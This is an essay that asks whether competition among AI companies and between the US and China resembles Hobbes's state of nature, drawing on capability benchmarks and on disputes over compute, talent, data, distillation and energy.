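# Whether competition among AI developers resembles a Hobbesian state of nature

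## Hobbes's argument and the two AI races it is applied to

Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) was an English philosopher best known for *Leviathan*, a defence of strong government published in 1651, at the end of the English Civil War. In it he argued that people would be at war if nobody governed them. He called this "the condition of mere nature"; most later writers call it the state of nature. He thought people could leave it only by setting up a common power, an authority strong enough to make everyone follow the rules and keep their promises.

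Developers of artificial intelligence can seem to be in a Hobbesian state of nature. A handful of companies are competing to build the most capable systems, and so are the United States and China. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes both contests as barely controlled. How closely they resemble a state of nature depends on what Hobbes argued, which is more precise than his reputation for gloom suggests.

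### The argument of chapter 13

The argument takes up a few pages of *Leviathan*. Hobbes wrote it as running prose, but it breaks up fairly naturally into five premises and a conclusion:

1. People are roughly equal in ability. Some are stronger or cleverer than others, but the weakest can still kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining forces, so everyone has some hope of getting what they want.
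2. People want things that they cannot share. When two people want the same thing and only one can have it, they become enemies. This is the cause of quarrel that Hobbes calls competition.
3. People distrust one another. Anyone who plants a field or builds a house has to expect others to come and take it, and the takers have to expect the same from whoever comes next. The most reasonable protection is anticipation: mastering other people, by force or trickery, before they can master you. Hobbes's word for the distrust is diffidence, which then meant a lack of faith in others and had little to do with shyness.
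4. Some people seek glory. They enjoy conquest and carry it further than their safety requires. People also fight over slights to their reputation, even a word or a smile.
5. No common power stands over them all.
6. Therefore they are at war, each against each.

Hobbes's premises depend on one another. Equality matters because people don't start fights they have no hope of winning. Pomona College's teaching notes in *The State of Nature* (2019) treat equality as a threshold that people meet if they can kill each other at all, however unequal they are otherwise. The notes also point out that Hobbes leaves some assumptions unstated, such as that people are willing to kill and that fighting over scarce goods is easier than dividing them. A few people who seek glory through conquest may be enough to cause wider conflict. Hobbes thought that people who would happily stay within modest bounds could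 not survive for long on defence alone, so the conquerors force them to expand too.

The conclusion is milder than it sounds, because Hobbes used "war" in an unusual sense. He compared it to foul weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. War, likewise, is any period in which people are known to be willing to fight and have "no assurance to the contrary", and all other time is peace. Two neighbours could therefore be at war for years without fighting. They would still suffer heavily, since nobody farms, builds or trades if they can't count on keeping the proceeds. The loss of this work, together with constant fear of violent death, makes life in the state of nature "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short".

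According to Hobbes, everyone in the state of nature has a "right of nature", the liberty to use their own power however they judge best to preserve their own life. The right covers only self-preservation, but each person judges what that requires, and almost anything might turn out to be necessary. In practice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* explains, it therefore becomes a right to everything, which Hobbes extends even to other people's bodies. The right is a bare liberty, meaning that everyone has it and nobody has a duty to respect it. Nothing in the state of nature is unjust, including a surprise attack, and nobody owns anything beyond what they can hold.

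Hobbes argued that people still have reason to seek peace where they have some hope of it. They should give up their right to everything if others will too. But no one has to go first and become prey, and Hobbes thought promises alone were too weak to solve this problem.

Hobbes's argument does not depend on people being wicked. He asked his readers to notice that they arm themselves for a journey, lock their doors at night and lock their chests even against their own children and servants, all in a country with laws and officers. He wrote that they accuse other people by these precautions as much as he does by his words, but that neither he nor they accuse human nature. In his view, desires are not sins, and neither are the actions that follow from them until a law forbids those actions. The Pomona College notes give a starker version, in which two people have no wish to fight, but each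 suspects that the other is afraid of an attack, and both know that whoever strikes first has the advantage of surprise. Each then has to consider attacking to forestall an attack that the other might launch by mistake.

Scholars disagree about what causes the conflict in Hobbes's state of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three readings. People may be shortsighted and damage their own long-term interests. They may be rational but in a situation where the sensible choice for each is bad for all. Or the conflict may come from pride, envy and spite, in everyone or only in a few. The choice of reading matters for AI because each suggests a different remedy. Better foresight would help shortsighted people, but it would not help rational people in the second situation, who need someone to change their incentives.

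Hobbes gave three examples of this condition, though he didn't claim that the whole world had ever lived this way. The first was peoples without government, among whom he counted many in America, a judgment based on what the Pomona College notes call armchair anthropology. The second was civil war, which shows how people who used to live under a government behave once it collapses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as his most significant case. The third was sovereigns, the rulers of independent states, whom he compared to gladiators with their weapons pointed at each other.

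Hobbes himself applied the argument to states. The first objection to extending it to companies is that they are organisations, while its premises about fear of death and love of glory seem to be about individuals. I don't think this objection is very serious.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that competition, diffidence and glory may be just as disastrous among small groups. The Pomona College notes suggest that "war of every group against every group" would have been the more accurate phrase. It is harder to say whether companies satisfy the fifth premise, because they operate inside states.

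### The companies and the states

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines racing as acting mainly to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) before others do. Someone who accepts that goal has two priorities: to avoid slowing down their own work and to slow down their competitors'. The second gives rivals a reason to fear each other that simply working fast does not.

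The main American companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, which now appears in rankings as SpaceXAI. China has a much wider field. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance, and observes that they compete as fiercely with one another as with foreign rivals. The competing companies therefore don't divide neatly into an American team and a Chinese one.

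In early December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the most capable AI models. According to *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, by the Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026), their best models score 65, 62 and 62 on a capability index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, while the strongest Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47 and ranks twelfth. The same Kimi model ranked fourth on the previous version of the index, before the firm made its tests harder in late October.

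The rivalry among states is chiefly between the United States and China. It overlaps with the commercial rivalry, since companies build the leading models in both countries, but there is a good reason to judge the two separately. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, and that this is hard to do beyond the borders of a sovereign state. American companies are subject to a government that could regulate them, whether or not it does, while no government has authority over both the United States and China.

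Ferguson thinks that this difference currently matters little. He lists nine constraints on the race, including chips, electricity, engineers, capital and public anger, and says that US regulation is not one of them. His evidence, as of June 2026, is that the federal centre for AI standards had a budget of $10 million, less than a top laboratory might pay one senior researcher. The White House had urged Congress not to create a new AI regulator. A presidential order signed that month asked some companies to voluntarily submit powerful models for government review 30 days before release.

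Ferguson compares the companies to the five mafia families of *The Godfather*, fighting over a new market while the authorities look on helplessly. One of his examples is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave more than 50 large organisations access to Mythos, a model that is good at finding security holes in software. Anthropic presented the project as a precaution, but Ferguson reads it as a threat to Anthropic's rivals, made by displaying the weapon to the industry's biggest customers.

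The contest between states worries him more. He likens the American lead to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, and argues that Chinese leaders could reasonably expect an American attack before they catch up. China might then act first, most plausibly by taking control of Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. He wants a binding agreement among the companies and arms control between the two governments. He expects calmer relations between the governments to make the companies less ruthless too.

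### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that the AI race is a state of nature could mean at least three things:

- The trap claim: each developer acts sensibly by its own lights, and together they produce a result that all of them dislike.
- The fear claim: rivals are afraid of each other, and nothing assures any of them that the others will hold back.
- The war claim: rivals are at war in Hobbes's sense, so that each is known to be willing to fight and nothing gives assurance to the contrary.

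The trap claim is the most common. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that incentives make it impossible for any company or country to slow down alone. An episode from early 2026 shows the mechanism. Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the department cut its use of them and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, though it said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. Anthropic lost a customer, which quickly found another supplier. But the episode also shows a government punishing a company that defied it, which makes it harder to argue from the trap claim to a full state of nature, which has no common authority.

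There are two reasons to doubt the trap claim itself. First, the developers may not really dislike the result. The headline of Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) implies that they do, but the article also quotes a New York politician on technology companies' long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to pursue the opposite. Second, Grace argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that going fast is not clearly good for the developers even from a selfish point of view. She grants that this is hard to get across when the people involved are visibly racing and say so. If she is right, the developers are making a mistake, which is closer to the shortsighted reading of Hobbes than to the trap.

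The fear claim is most plausible for states. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states with no central authority above them build up their strength for security, without any desire to dominate, because threats can appear suddenly and help may not come. This is Hobbes's motive of diffidence without his motive of glory. But it is a general theory of how states behave, and there is less direct evidence about what Chinese leaders fear. Ferguson cites an article by China's head of state security that calls for research into the risks of frontier technologies and for special protection of strategic assets. This fits with fear of an American attack, but a cautious official might write the same thing without expecting one.

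Fear alone doesn't make a state of nature either. The householder who locks his chests fears his neighbours even though he lives under a government. Unlike people in the state of nature, he has some assurance that an attacker will face punishment.

Evidence for the trap claim does even less to establish the war claim. Fishing crews can empty a sea that all of them want to keep full, because each reasons correctly that its own restraint would only leave more fish for the others. They are in a trap, but they may have no wish to attack each other. Hobbes had actual battle in mind, so evidence that AI developers are at war would have to show a known willingness to fight physically, not just to cut prices, release products earlier or poach engineers.

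This evidence is mostly missing for the companies. The mafia comparison makes the gap easy to overlook, because the families in *The Godfather* kill people, whereas Ferguson's main example of corporate menace is a programme of early access to a product. Hobbes also expected industry to decline where people could not count on keeping what they made, yet Ferguson assumes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle will invest between $4 trillion and $9 trillion over five years. Some of that money may well be wasted, but companies don't spend on this scale if they expect a rival to seize their data centres.

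For the states, by contrast, the claim that they are at war is too easy to establish. Hobbes held that sovereigns are always in a posture of war simply because they are independent of one another. By that standard, the United States and China were at war long before either had a language model, so the question is whether AI makes their condition more dangerous.

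## Rough equality: whether any developer is too strong to be threatened

The rest of Hobbes's argument depends on rough equality, because someone nobody could hurt would have little reason to distrust others. Hobbes says the weakest can kill the strongest, either by "secret machination" or by "confederacy with others that are in ...". As someone becomes more dangerous, more people share the danger and so have a reason to join forces against them.

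Hobbes thought people were even more equal in mind than in body. He took prudence to be just experience, which people gain equally if they spend the same time on the same things. But he made an exception for science, the skill of reasoning from general rules, which he thought very few people had. That exception makes his argument harder to apply to AI laboratories.

Hobbes derives "equality of hope" from equality of ability, and this shared hope is why neither side gives way. Parties can be equal in capability, in hope of winning, or in vulnerability. People armed with knives and clubs who are equal in one of these are mostly equal in the others, but the same may not be true of AI developers. Similarly, a country with a few hundred nuclear weapons can be far weaker than one with thousands and still be able to destroy the stronger country's cities.

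### How far apart the developers are

People usually measure gaps in AI capability in months. The research institute Epoch AI combines many test results into one scale, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so dividing a gap in points by that rate gives a rough gap in time. The leading developers stood as follows in data from 1 September 2026.

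| Developer | Highest-scoring model | Score | Months behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | under 1 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5.2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro (August version) | 155.2 | 6.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6.3 |

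The margin of error for the top two models is about three points either way, so either could have been ahead. Google's position is probably misleading, because Flash is its line of smaller, cheaper models, and the newest of its larger Pro models in the data dates from February.

OpenAI has held first place on Epoch AI's scale for about four fifths of the time since March 2023, but it never got far enough ahead to stop others from overtaking it. The lead has changed hands nine times, always among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Google's two spells at the top lasted 16 and 23 days. Some of the changes may be noise, since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 by only 0.3 of a point.

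The gap between countries is wider and has lasted longer. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind American models. CAISI assumes that a model's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and estimates both from which questions models answer correctly. It then finds the American model closest in ability and checks when that model came out.

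DeepSeek's own test results suggest a much smaller gap. According to CAISI, they put V4 Pro about level with American models that were two months old. But in its technical paper, quoted in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek acknowledged a longer lag of three to six months.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro scored 90% on a well-known public set of science questions, against 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private programming test that CAISI built, it scored 44% against 78%. CAISI's figure is probably the best of the three, because it committed to its tests before seeing the results and developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen. But CAISI belongs to one of the two governments in the race, which is a reason for caution.

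Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, are not far behind the frontier. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. It measured the lag each day by finding the latest date on which the leading model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. The lag grows to six months if the open model must score strictly higher than the model it is catching up with. *How far behind are open models?* argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so the true lag could be closer to eight months. It also finds much the same trend in public and private tests, which suggests that at least the trend is real.

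Even a lag of eight months is short. Open-weight models let every newcomer start not far behind the leaders, and this matters more for equality among developers than how the top three companies rank.

Computing power is much less equal. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used more than 80 times as much computation to train Grok 4 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, though it labels the Grok figure speculative. The two models have almost the same score, but Kimi came out six months later. In this case, the extra computation seems to have given xAI a head start but no lasting superiority. These figures cover only single models, however, and a company's total stock of chips also limits how many experiments it can run and how many customers it can serve.

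### Hope and vulnerability

The best evidence about hope is that companies keep entering the race. Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, entered in June 2026 with a model trained entirely on Chinese chips. Gul reports that by the end of the month the model was among the three most popular on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Popularity there depends on price as well as quality, so this shows that a newcomer can hope to win customers, but not that it can hope to build the most powerful system first. Only a few companies have a realistic hope of that, and Gul describes the frontier as largely a contest among three.

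Hobbes's argument relies most on equality of vulnerability, which depends less on the rankings. According to Gul, DeepSeek's rise to fame in early 2025 wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks. Epoch AI's scores put DeepSeek's R1 model about three points below OpenAI's o1, which was already on sale. So a company can badly hurt its rivals with a model that is worse than theirs. But a fall in share prices is far less serious than death, and the American companies survived it.

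Hacking comes closer to what Hobbes meant by secret machination. In July 2026, British and American government evaluators tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi still took over the whole network in one attempt out of ten, and an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success.

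The test network had no active defenders, and a real laboratory would be much harder to break into. But attacks are also getting cheap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's makers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users.

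A lead gives the stronger side some protection, because it can use its better models to find and repair its own weaknesses first. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, treats the gap as preparation time for defenders. It found that the best open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, with the lower figure coming from 70 short tasks and the higher one from simulated attacks on whole networks. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months. A strong developer therefore gets perhaps half a year to prepare for each new kind of attack, but it can still be threatened.

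### Strength that nobody can see

In chapter 14 Hobbes writes that in the state of nature "the inequality of power is not discerned, but by the event of battle". He uses this to explain why fear of other people doesn't make anyone keep their promises there. If nobody knows who would win a fight, the strong can't count on frightening the weak into keeping their word. The remark also strengthens his premise of rough equality, because unequal people will act like equals as long as neither side knows which is stronger.

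Capability tests show only roughly who is stronger, so they may not make battle unnecessary. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that progress comes in jumps, when companies release models, so a lagging model rarely matches any earlier model exactly. The measured gap therefore depends on whether one compares the lagging model with the next model above it, compares it with the next model below it, or fits smooth lines.

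The tests also miss models that companies keep to themselves. Epoch AI warns that the leading laboratories don't always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, profit or competition. How much this matters depends on whether rivals hold back equally:

true lead = public lead + months the leader holds back − months the follower holds back

The apparent gap between two laboratories differs from the true gap when one keeps its models private for longer than the other. If two laboratories look level and each keeps its best model private for three months, they really are level. But if a follower looks eight months behind and releases everything at once, while the leader holds back for three months, the true gap is 11 months. Nobody outside the two companies can calculate the true gap with confidence, and each company knows only its own delay.

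This uncertainty could make conflict more or less likely. A weaker party may keep competing because it doesn't know how far behind it is, or hold back because the leader could be hiding something much stronger. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which states are unsure of one another's capabilities and miscalculate, and that a faster and more open race might therefore be safer. In the same collection, Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed is also dangerous, because it makes developers cut corners.

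### A lead too large to catch

The hardest case for Hobbes's premise of rough equality is a developer whose AI systems speed up its own research so much that nobody can catch it. Its lead in capability could grow even if its lead in time stayed the same. A rival might reach every milestone seven months later, including the point at which its own research speeds up, but the leader would make more progress in those seven months than it used to.

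Something like this has already happened on a small scale. Epoch AI found that the best scores rose by six points a year among older models and by 14 points a year after September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before answering. A seven-month lag, which meant a gap of about 3.5 points at the old rate, now means a gap of about eight. The important question is whether the leader could use its head start to make itself safe from everyone else.

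If one developer became too strong for the others to threaten, there would be no general war. Hobbes thought that people in the state of nature would go on mastering others until they saw "no other power great enough to endanger" them. Ordinary people never reach that point because they are too nearly equal, but a developer with a large enough lead might. Its rivals would then have good reason to accept its terms. Hobbes held that a weaker prince who makes a bad peace out of fear has to keep it, unless some new cause of fear arises. The outcome would be domination, and the leader might become the common power whose absence defines the state of nature.

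There are some reasons to expect a lead like this. CFR suggests the American lead over China may already be widening, because American companies use AI to speed up work on their next models. Secrecy would help too, since rivals find it harder to copy a model they can't use.

There are also good reasons to doubt a runaway. Scores since September 2024 fit a straight line, whereas in a runaway they should curve upwards. In mid-August 2026 the trend implied a best score of 164.5, and the actual best was 162.5, within Epoch AI's margin of error. The earlier acceleration also has a more ordinary explanation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that it roughly coincided with reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. Those methods spread quickly. None of this rules out a runaway, because the scores cover only public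 models, and equal gains in score needn't mean equal gains in the ability to do research.

A runaway lead also looks less likely between companies than between countries. Anthropic's and OpenAI's public models were less than a month apart, so any advance that let AI speed up research would probably reach both companies at nearly the same time. The gap between the United States and China is seven or eight months, which gives the leader more time to pull ahead. But even with a large lead, the United States would have to overcome China's nuclear weapons, an obstacle no company faces from a rival.

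The political scientist James Fearon, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even a massive lead in AI wouldn't let a state disarm a nuclear rival. The state would have to find and destroy nearly all the rival's weapons in an attack it could never properly rehearse. The rival could respond with decoys, random movements, systems cut off from any network and other ways of delivering a bomb. Fearon also doesn't expect AI to produce a perfect defence. He worries more that it will help individuals and small groups make biological and chemical weapons, which would bring the world closer to Hobbes's picture, in which the weakest can kill the strongest.

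I find Fearon's argument persuasive for leads of the size seen so far. It is weaker for a system that is far better than people at finding submarines or designing defences, because it rests partly on how hard those tasks are. Even if Fearon is right, leaders may believe otherwise, and Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, regardless of what it can do. A government that wrongly thought its rival was about to become untouchable would feel the same pressure to act as one that was right.

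## Competition: compute, talent, data and energy

Hobbes names competition as the first cause of quarrel, and he means something narrower than rivalry in general. The rivals want something that "they cannot both enjoy", and each tries to destroy or subdue the other to get it. The loser may forfeit far more than the thing in dispute, since people who fight for gain use violence to become masters of other people's "persons, wives, children, and cattle".

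Companies in a market also want things they can't all have, but a third party decides who gets them. If two companies bid for a shipment of chips, the seller picks one. The other keeps its money, its staff and the chips it already had. Hobbes describes a similar contest in chapter 14, where someone offers a prize to whoever finishes a race first. The winner has the prize "as due" because the person who offered it gave away the right to it.

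The most important inputs to AI are compute (the computing power of specialised chips), skilled researchers, data and electricity. Developers compete for an input in Hobbes's sense if one developer's use of it prevents another's, and only their own force or fraud decides who gets it. Fraud counts because Hobbes calls force and fraud the "two cardinal virtues" of war.

### Compute

A chip that is training one company's model can't train another's at the same time, so compute easily meets the first half of the definition. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world's stock of AI computing power was doubling about every seven months, but an individual company can't get more at short notice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring in. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s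 $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), he worried that customers might go to competitors if Anthropic bought too little, and that it might not be able to pay if it bought too much.

Anthropic had to disclose its commitments when it offered shares to the public in autumn 2026. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company put its future spending on compute and infrastructure at $542 billion to $567 billion in its first public filing, on 26 October. A week later the figure was $895.4 billion, and on 10 November it rose to $900.9 billion. Anthropic may not spend all of this, because $213.8 billion of the November total comes with conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

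Running short of compute is expensive. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives this spending as the reason an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. Anthropic rented more chips and accepted the loss, whereas a developer in a state of nature would consider seizing a competitor's chips.

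Anthropic rents much of its compute from its rivals. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply it with compute, sell competing AI products, own stakes in it and buy its models. Forlini also reports deals for up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Google may provide $20 billion in financing for Anthropic's infrastructure, and Amazon $15 billion. In Hobbes's state of nature, competitors try to destroy or subdue each other, and people with that aim don't usually lend a rival money to expand.

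These ties give the suppliers some power. Anthropic told investors that its suppliers might put their own computing needs first, and might learn things about its business that would help them compete with it. It is trying to depend on them less by leasing its own data centres, for $125.2 billion in rent over five years. This is a sensible precaution, but it is still a purchase. Buyers are in a different position when a government shuts them out of the market, as American export controls on advanced chips do to Chinese companies.

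### Talent

A researcher can usually work for only one developer at a time. The supply of experienced people also grows slowly, because few have trained a frontier model and the best place to learn how is a company that already trains them.

AI developers compete for researchers partly through pay. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Lucas Beyer, one of the researchers who moved to Meta, denied receiving one. The New York Times reported that summer that Meta had hired Matt Deitke, aged 24, for about $250 million over four years after he turned down roughly half as much. In January 2026 OpenAI rehired Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, who had left and helped found a rival, Thinking Machines Lab.

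After Meta hired several of OpenAI's researchers, OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, told colleagues it felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". His reaction is understandable, but Meta had to persuade people who were free to refuse, and some did, whereas Hobbes's invader makes himself master of other people by force. OpenAI also kept its models and chips, and could respond by paying its staff more.

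In one respect, hiring a rival's researchers resembles taking something from the rival, because they bring knowledge of what worked and what failed, and their old employer can't get it back. A company can sue over trade secrets, but much of this knowledge is experience and judgment that a former employee is free to use.

### Data, distillation and stolen weights

Data differs from compute, talent and energy because two companies can train on the same book without either getting less of it. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would have used all public human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032. This may slow everyone's progress, but it gives nobody a reason to fight over the text, because training on it doesn't use it up. Models can also generate new training data, at a rate limited mostly by compute.

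Data becomes exclusive when someone controls access to it, and licensing it is then an ordinary sale. The New York Times, for example, agreed in May 2025 to license its articles to Amazon, reportedly for $20 million to $25 million a year. Scraping, which means automatically copying material from websites, often without asking, is closer to taking. Anthropic went further and downloaded books from pirate libraries. Because a court could have made it pay more, it agreed in September 2025 to settle a lawsuit over the books for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

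Anthropic was not competing with the people who wrote those books, but distillation lets one developer take from another. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make small versions of large ones. Doing it to a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of service, so it tends to require false identities.

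In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. The evidence came from Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in tighter restrictions on Chinese competitors. OpenAI had made a similar accusation about DeepSeek's R1 model a year earlier. In material published with its *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek replied that it had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages it trained on probably included text written by AI. The reply does not address the later accusation about Claude.

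Covert distillation is part purchase and part invasion. The distiller gets access by deceit, which fits Hobbes's description of war, but it may also pay the normal price for every answer. The victim keeps its model but loses some of its advantage. *The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) summarises Anthropic's warning to investors that distillation could let competitors launch cheaper products and reproduce a model's abilities without its safety controls.

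Stealing a model's weights is a much clearer case of invasion. The weights are the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. A single theft could give the thief what the owner spent months and a great deal of money to produce, while distillation yields only an imitation.

The comparison with Hobbes is imperfect even here, because a developer whose weights are copied, unlike an owner whose cattle are stolen, still has a working model and loses only exclusive use of it. For a developer whose business depends on being ahead, that exclusivity may still be most of what the model was worth.

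Anthropic put off training a new frontier model for more than a month to strengthen its defences against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models were less than a month apart in September, so the delay may have more than erased Anthropic's lead. Hobbes expected insecurity to cause this kind of loss. But Anthropic describes model weights as a target for espionage by states, so its fear of theft has as much to do with rivalry among countries as with rivalry among companies.

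### Energy

Electricity that runs one data centre can't run another, and its supply grows more slowly than that of chips. The International Energy Agency estimated in April 2025 that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and would use about 945 by 2030. It also found that a new transmission line typically takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies. A developer can therefore have its chips and building ready and still be waiting for a grid connection.

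Some developers avoid part of the wait by arranging their own power supply. In June 2025 Meta agreed to buy the output of a nuclear plant in Clinton, Illinois, about 1.1 gigawatts, for 20 years. xAI put gas turbines next to its data centre in Memphis. In July 2025 the county health department gave it a permit for 15 of them, despite objections from residents and campaigners who feared air pollution.

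Developers who get electricity from the grid mostly compete for it through prices, queues and permits, and the people who lose out are often outside the AI industry. PJM, which runs the grid for 13 American states and Washington, DC, holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available when demand is high. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for the year beginning in June 2024 to about $329 for the year beginning in June 2026, and growing demand from data centres was a major reason. Households pay for some of that increase in their bills. They may resent it with good reason, but nobody is taking their property by force, as people do in Hobbes's state of nature.

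### Mine and thine

In Hobbes's state of nature, there is "no mine and thine distinct" and "no place for industry, because the fruit thereof is uncertain". In chapter 15 he adds that property begins only when a government can force people to keep their agreements.

AI companies have property in this sense. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. No company could hold on to that much money by its own strength. Anthropic relies on the law to protect it, and its investors rely on the law too. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that it is a criminal offence to claim that a regulator has approved the shares.

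AI competition also leaves a place for industry, although its fruit is uncertain. Customers may want less AI than the companies expect, and Anthropic may owe money for capacity that it never uses. But Hobbes was writing about the risk of seizure. Investors routinely accept the risk of low demand if the possible return is high enough. They would treat the risk of seizure differently, but the trillions in Ferguson's forecast suggest that they don't expect it.

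The length of Anthropic's commitments, more than their size, shows that suppliers build because they expect courts to enforce their contracts. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic expects to pay $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, and that some payments extend to 2045. An earlier version of the plan relied largely on contracts that nobody could cancel, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

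Heavy investment in compute is good evidence that AI companies are not in a state of nature with one another. Some of it probably comes from fear of falling behind, and states at risk of attack also spend heavily, on fortresses and guns. But a fortress is useful because property is insecure, whereas a rented data centre is useful only if the landlord, the power company and the neighbours all respect the tenant's rights. The investment is much weaker evidence about states, since each can protect industry inside its own borders while threatening the other.

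Hobbes's description fits the theft of model weights better. If foreign hackers copy a model, no court can make them return it or confirm that they have deleted every copy. To that extent, a developer keeps exclusive control of its model only as long as its own security holds.

### Goods that nobody can afford to lose

Hobbes could have replied to the evidence from investment. In *Hobbes and game theory revisited*, Eggers (2011) argues that Hobbes's war doesn't require scarcity everywhere or violence in every encounter. He distinguishes three situations. In the first, people can get what they need without competing. In the second, they compete for something they want but could live without, and anyone of moderate ambition would give it up rather than fight. In the third, they compete for something each of them needs to survive.

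The war starts when people compete for goods they need to survive. Suppose two people find only enough food to keep one of them alive, and neither can find any more.

| | B tries to take the food | B gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| **A tries to take the food** | Each has some chance of surviving | A survives and B dies |
| **A gives it up** | A dies and B survives | Both die |

Both people prefer certain survival to a chance of survival, and a chance of survival to certain death. Each is better off trying to take the food, whatever the other does. This is worse than a situation in which trust would leave both better off, because here both die if both hold back. Eggers calls the contest zero-sum, meaning that one person gains exactly what the other loses. Strictly, this is true only once he has ruled out giving up the food, which he does because he argues that Hobbes's people could never choose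 certain death.

Even a few such contests make the rest of life worse. People who know they might have to fight over food will try to build up stores and power in advance, so that they never depend on something they don't already have. They may then attack others who seem peaceful. Insecurity also discourages farming, which makes food scarcer and causes more fights. A government can reverse this process by protecting farmers, who then grow more.

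Parts of Eggers's account resemble the AI industry. It requires only partial scarcity, limited to certain times or places, and the price Anthropic paid for short-term compute suggests that such scarcity exists. Anthropic's move towards its own data centres also looks like an effort to avoid depending on rivals for compute it needs. But compute shortages have mainly led to more data centres and chip factories being built, which is the response to scarcity that Eggers expects under a government.

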